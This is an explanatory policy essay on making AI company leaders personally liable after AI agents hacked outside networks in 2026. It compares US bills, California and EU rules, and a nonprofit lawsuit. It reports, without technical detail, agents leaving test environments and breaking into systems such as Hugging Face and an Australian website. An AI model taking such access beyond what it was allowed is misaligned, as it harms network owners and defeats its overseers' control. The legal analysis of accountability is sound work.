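In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Leaders need staff to bring them warnings, and employees who cannot tell what the three did wrong may raise fewer concerns, even if the dismissals were justified. OpenAI could reduce that risk by publishing the rule it applied and letting an outside reviewer examine both the dismissals and the decision to wait before telling Australia.

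## Proposals to make AI leaders personally answerable

*AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that prosecutors had brought no criminal charges over the AI agent incidents by 13 October 2026. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, assumes a human hacker. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that some legal experts think a criminal case would be very hard to prove because there is no evidence that developers designed their models to break into other networks.

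The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) thinks existing law could apply to some developers. One offence in the Act requires only recklessness about the damage, and a company that disabled a model's safeguards but left it connected to outside networks might meet that standard. But the offence also requires someone to have intentionally accessed a computer without permission, and an engineer who never expected an agent to leave its test environment did not intend that access, however careless she was.

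### Who would be liable, and for what

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to amend the Act to cover AI agents. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, outlines the main terms of their AI Agent Accountability Act. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further and make building superintelligence punishable by prison, according to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

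Other proposals are not yet bills. The investor Giorgos Tsetis argues in *Fortune* for personal consequences (Tsetis, 2026, *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*). At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested a rule for injuries and deaths (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*).

| Proposal | Who is liable | Conduct | State of mind | Penalty |
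|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Murphy, operators | Whoever runs an AI agent | Running an agent that causes damage or loss by hacking | Knowledge or recklessness | Criminal and civil |
| Hawley–Murphy, developers | Whoever develops the agent | Failing to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place | Knew or should have known that the agent could hack | Criminal and civil |
| Sanders–Casar | Any person or entity | Violating the ban on superintelligence or the pause on advanced AI, or trying to | Not specified in the summary | Up to 20 years in prison for people, a "corporate death penalty" for entities |
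| Tsetis | Executives | Releasing a system despite known serious risks, underfunding safety teams, ignoring their warnings, or hiding problems | Mainly knowledge | Civil or criminal |
| Ohm | Developers and deployers | A cyber incident involving AI that causes serious injury or death | None | Civil liability |

Neither bill has become law. Hawley and Murphy announced theirs on 1 October, but reports differ on whether they had introduced it. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported that day that they had, while LaCasse wrote the next day of "plans to introduce" it. MeriTalk reports that Sanders introduced his bill on 3 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that he had not released the full text and that the bill's support was unclear.

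### Would the Hawley–Murphy bill reach executives?

Murphy said executives should be punished and might go to jail if their products caused damage. But the "developer" of an agent is normally a company, and a company's crime does not automatically make its executives guilty. Unless the bill specifies which executives are responsible for safeguards, prosecutors would have to show that a particular executive took part in the offence. An executive who set a tight release date and never asked about the safeguards might well escape punishment.

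The required state of mind also matters. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley described his plan as liability for "reckless" design. The words "should have known" set a lower standard, closer to negligence. After the disclosures of summer 2026, hardly any leading developer could claim not to know that its agents might hack, so most cases would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable.

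Several other bills mainly target companies. In April 2026, the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously passed Hawley's GUARD Act, which would impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots encourage children to harm themselves (Office of Sen. Hawley, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). The AI LEAD Act would create civil claims against developers. Its definition of a "person", which congress.wiki reproduces, covers individuals as well as companies, but victims would usually sue the company because it has more money.

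### Prison for building superintelligence

The Sanders–Casar bill would punish people for building a dangerous system, whether or not it had harmed anyone. Prosecutors would therefore not have to prove causation, the problem that defeated the prosecution over the wood mill explosion in Cheshire. Nor could defendants excuse themselves by saying that a disaster had seemed too unlikely to worry about. Sanders and Casar compare their penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

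A superintelligence is harder to recognize than a nuclear weapon. The bill would ban any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor might argue that existing models already qualify. The alternative definition covers systems able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", an ability nobody can test directly.

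The prison term would apply to any "person", so a junior engineer could face the same maximum as the chief executive who approved the project. Hundreds of people may contribute to a model, and most of them cannot stop its development. The bill would be fairer, and more useful against leaders, if it applied only to those who authorize or fund the training. Sanders and Casar would also pause advanced development until a new federal agency had written clear rules. Judging whether someone had broken one of those rules would be easier than judging whether a system was superintelligent.

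### The case for personal consequences

Tsetis co-founded Nutrafol, which sells hair growth supplements, and has invested in Anthropic and xAI. He argues that AI leaders can make billions from decisions that endanger the public, while only their companies are penalized if something goes wrong. He points out that an executive who misstates revenue to investors can be personally liable, and thinks endangering the public should be treated at least as seriously. He would punish leaders only for knowing endangerment, neglect of safety teams and concealment.

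His comparison with supplements has some basis in law. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of a supermarket chain after inspectors found rodents in one of its food warehouses. Although he had delegated sanitation, prosecutors did not have to prove that he intended or knew of each violation, because he had the authority to prevent or correct it. An executive who was powerless to do so would have a defence. The president was fined only $250, and a long prison sentence is much harder to justify under a rule that does not require knowledge.

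Tsetis says personal exposure made him look for dangers that weren't on any checklist and made sure problems reached him early. This is one founder's account of his own company, and research on deterrence gives only weak support to the idea that penalties would have the same effect elsewhere. His argument carries some extra weight because stricter rules could cost him money as an investor, although he also thinks the rules would help AI companies by building trust.

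### Duties already in force

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from the developer, a small sum for companies of this size.

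The Act names no executive, but it requires a large developer to give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns, and to report those concerns to its officers and directors at least once a quarter. A director who received such a report could not later claim to have been uninformed. The reporting duty mostly covers incidents that kill or injure people or reveal a greater risk of catastrophe, so a break-in at a statistics portal would probably not count.

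The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI assigns duties in more detail. Developers sign it voluntarily as a way of complying with the AI Act. Its safety chapter divides responsibility for the most serious risks into four parts and suggests who might hold each:

- A board committee oversees how the company manages the risks.
- Senior executives such as the head of research or product own the risks their work creates.
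- Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors the risks and does not also run the core business.
- An internal auditor or similar person checks that the arrangements work.

The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, which is close to Diane Vaughan's demand that leaders match goals to resources. But the code specifies posts rather than named individuals, and fines under the AI Act fall on the company. In British banking, by contrast, regulators approve each senior manager and can penalize them personally.

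At the White House in September 2026, several AI company leaders signed a commitment to internal risk controls, independent audits and board oversight of safety. President Trump called it "morally binding", but regulators cannot fine anyone for breaking it.

### Leaders' own warnings as evidence

AI leaders have been unusually frank about the dangers of their products, and critics have begun to use their statements in court. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Sam Altman saying in 2015 that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world". It also cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Anthropic warned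 in its share offering documents that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

These statements would make it hard for an executive to claim that he had never considered catastrophe. They are much weaker evidence of what he knew when he made a particular decision. Altman made his remark before OpenAI existed, and it does not show that he knew an agent might break into an Australian website in 2026. Vice Chancellor Zurn drew a similar distinction when she refused to treat "general risks" as warnings to Boeing's directors. Share offering documents are also weak evidence of what a leader believes, because companies list every danger they can think of, partly to protect themselves from claims by investors.

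A published safety framework can be better evidence because it is more specific. Suppose a developer's framework promises that no model able to hack will have live internet access without constant monitoring, and an executive approves a test without it. The framework would show that the company recognized the danger and considered monitoring a reasonable precaution, and the approval would show who decided to go without it. OpenAI's review of the Hugging Face break-in, published on 26 August, could serve a similar purpose in later cases. According to *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026), the review called the episode a "warning shot".

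Even strong evidence that an executive knew of a risk would not prove recklessness, because the risk must also have been unjustifiable. In *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, Swenson (2026) reports that some chief executives have supported slowing development so that safety measures can catch up. A prosecutor could use this to argue that they knew of a safer alternative. The executives would probably reply that slowing down alone would only let a less careful rival take the lead. That may be a fair answer about the industry's pace, but it doesn't explain why a company left a particular test unmonitored.

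The nonprofits may not need to prove what anyone knew, because California's Unfair Competition Law generally does not require intent. They are asking for a court order to stop development, not for damages, and no executive is a defendant. No court had ruled and no company had responded by 13 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). If the case proceeds, the nonprofits could try to question executives under oath, although California courts limit this for top executives at large companies.

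### Objections and how a law could meet them

At the September hearing, the Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to stay ahead of China. Tsetis responds to worries about innovation by saying that he built a multibillion-dollar business under personal liability. His example shows that a supplement company can succeed under such rules, but an AI developer might still slow down, and the rules are meant to cause some slowing. A law limited to knowing endangerment and concealment would probably place little burden on careful developers.

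A more serious difficulty is that nobody has settled what counts as a reasonable safeguard for an AI agent. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, notes that liability for such hacks may be unclear under existing law. Ohm is less worried, because courts have long applied flexible principles to new situations. His answer works well for damages, but it is unfair to imprison someone for failing to meet a standard that nobody had written down. A legislature could let courts develop the standard in civil cases against companies, and reserve criminal penalties for executives who break a written rule or knowingly take an unjustifiable risk. Ohm's strict liability rule avoids the question by making the company pay for serious injuries however careful it was.

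Hindsight bias could also affect how courts apply the Hawley–Murphy bill, since most cases would begin with a successful hack. If the law required executives to record their reasons for rejecting a warning before a release or a risky test, a court could judge the decision on that record.

Personal penalties could also make developers less candid. This objection is stronger for AI incidents than for budget cuts, because the evidence of an incident may exist only in the developer's logs. Suppose an executive who reports an incident has a one-in-five chance of a $1 million fine, which costs her $200,000 on average. If one hidden incident in ten comes to light, the fine for hiding it would have to exceed $2 million to make reporting cheaper. If the law cut the fine for prompt reporters to $100,000, reporting would cost $20,000 on average, and the fine for concealment would only have to exceed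 $200,000. The Hawley–Murphy bill would therefore work better alongside a duty to report. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July 2026, would create one, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

A company might also appoint a safety officer to take the blame, like the drug companies' "Vice President Responsible for Going to Jail". The EU code partly addresses this by making the executives who run research and products responsible for risks, and having a different executive monitor them. A law could go further and hold liable whoever had the power to delay a release or pay for more safeguards, whatever their title. The defence in *Park* would then protect a safety officer who asked for a delay and was overruled, but not the chief executive who overruled her.
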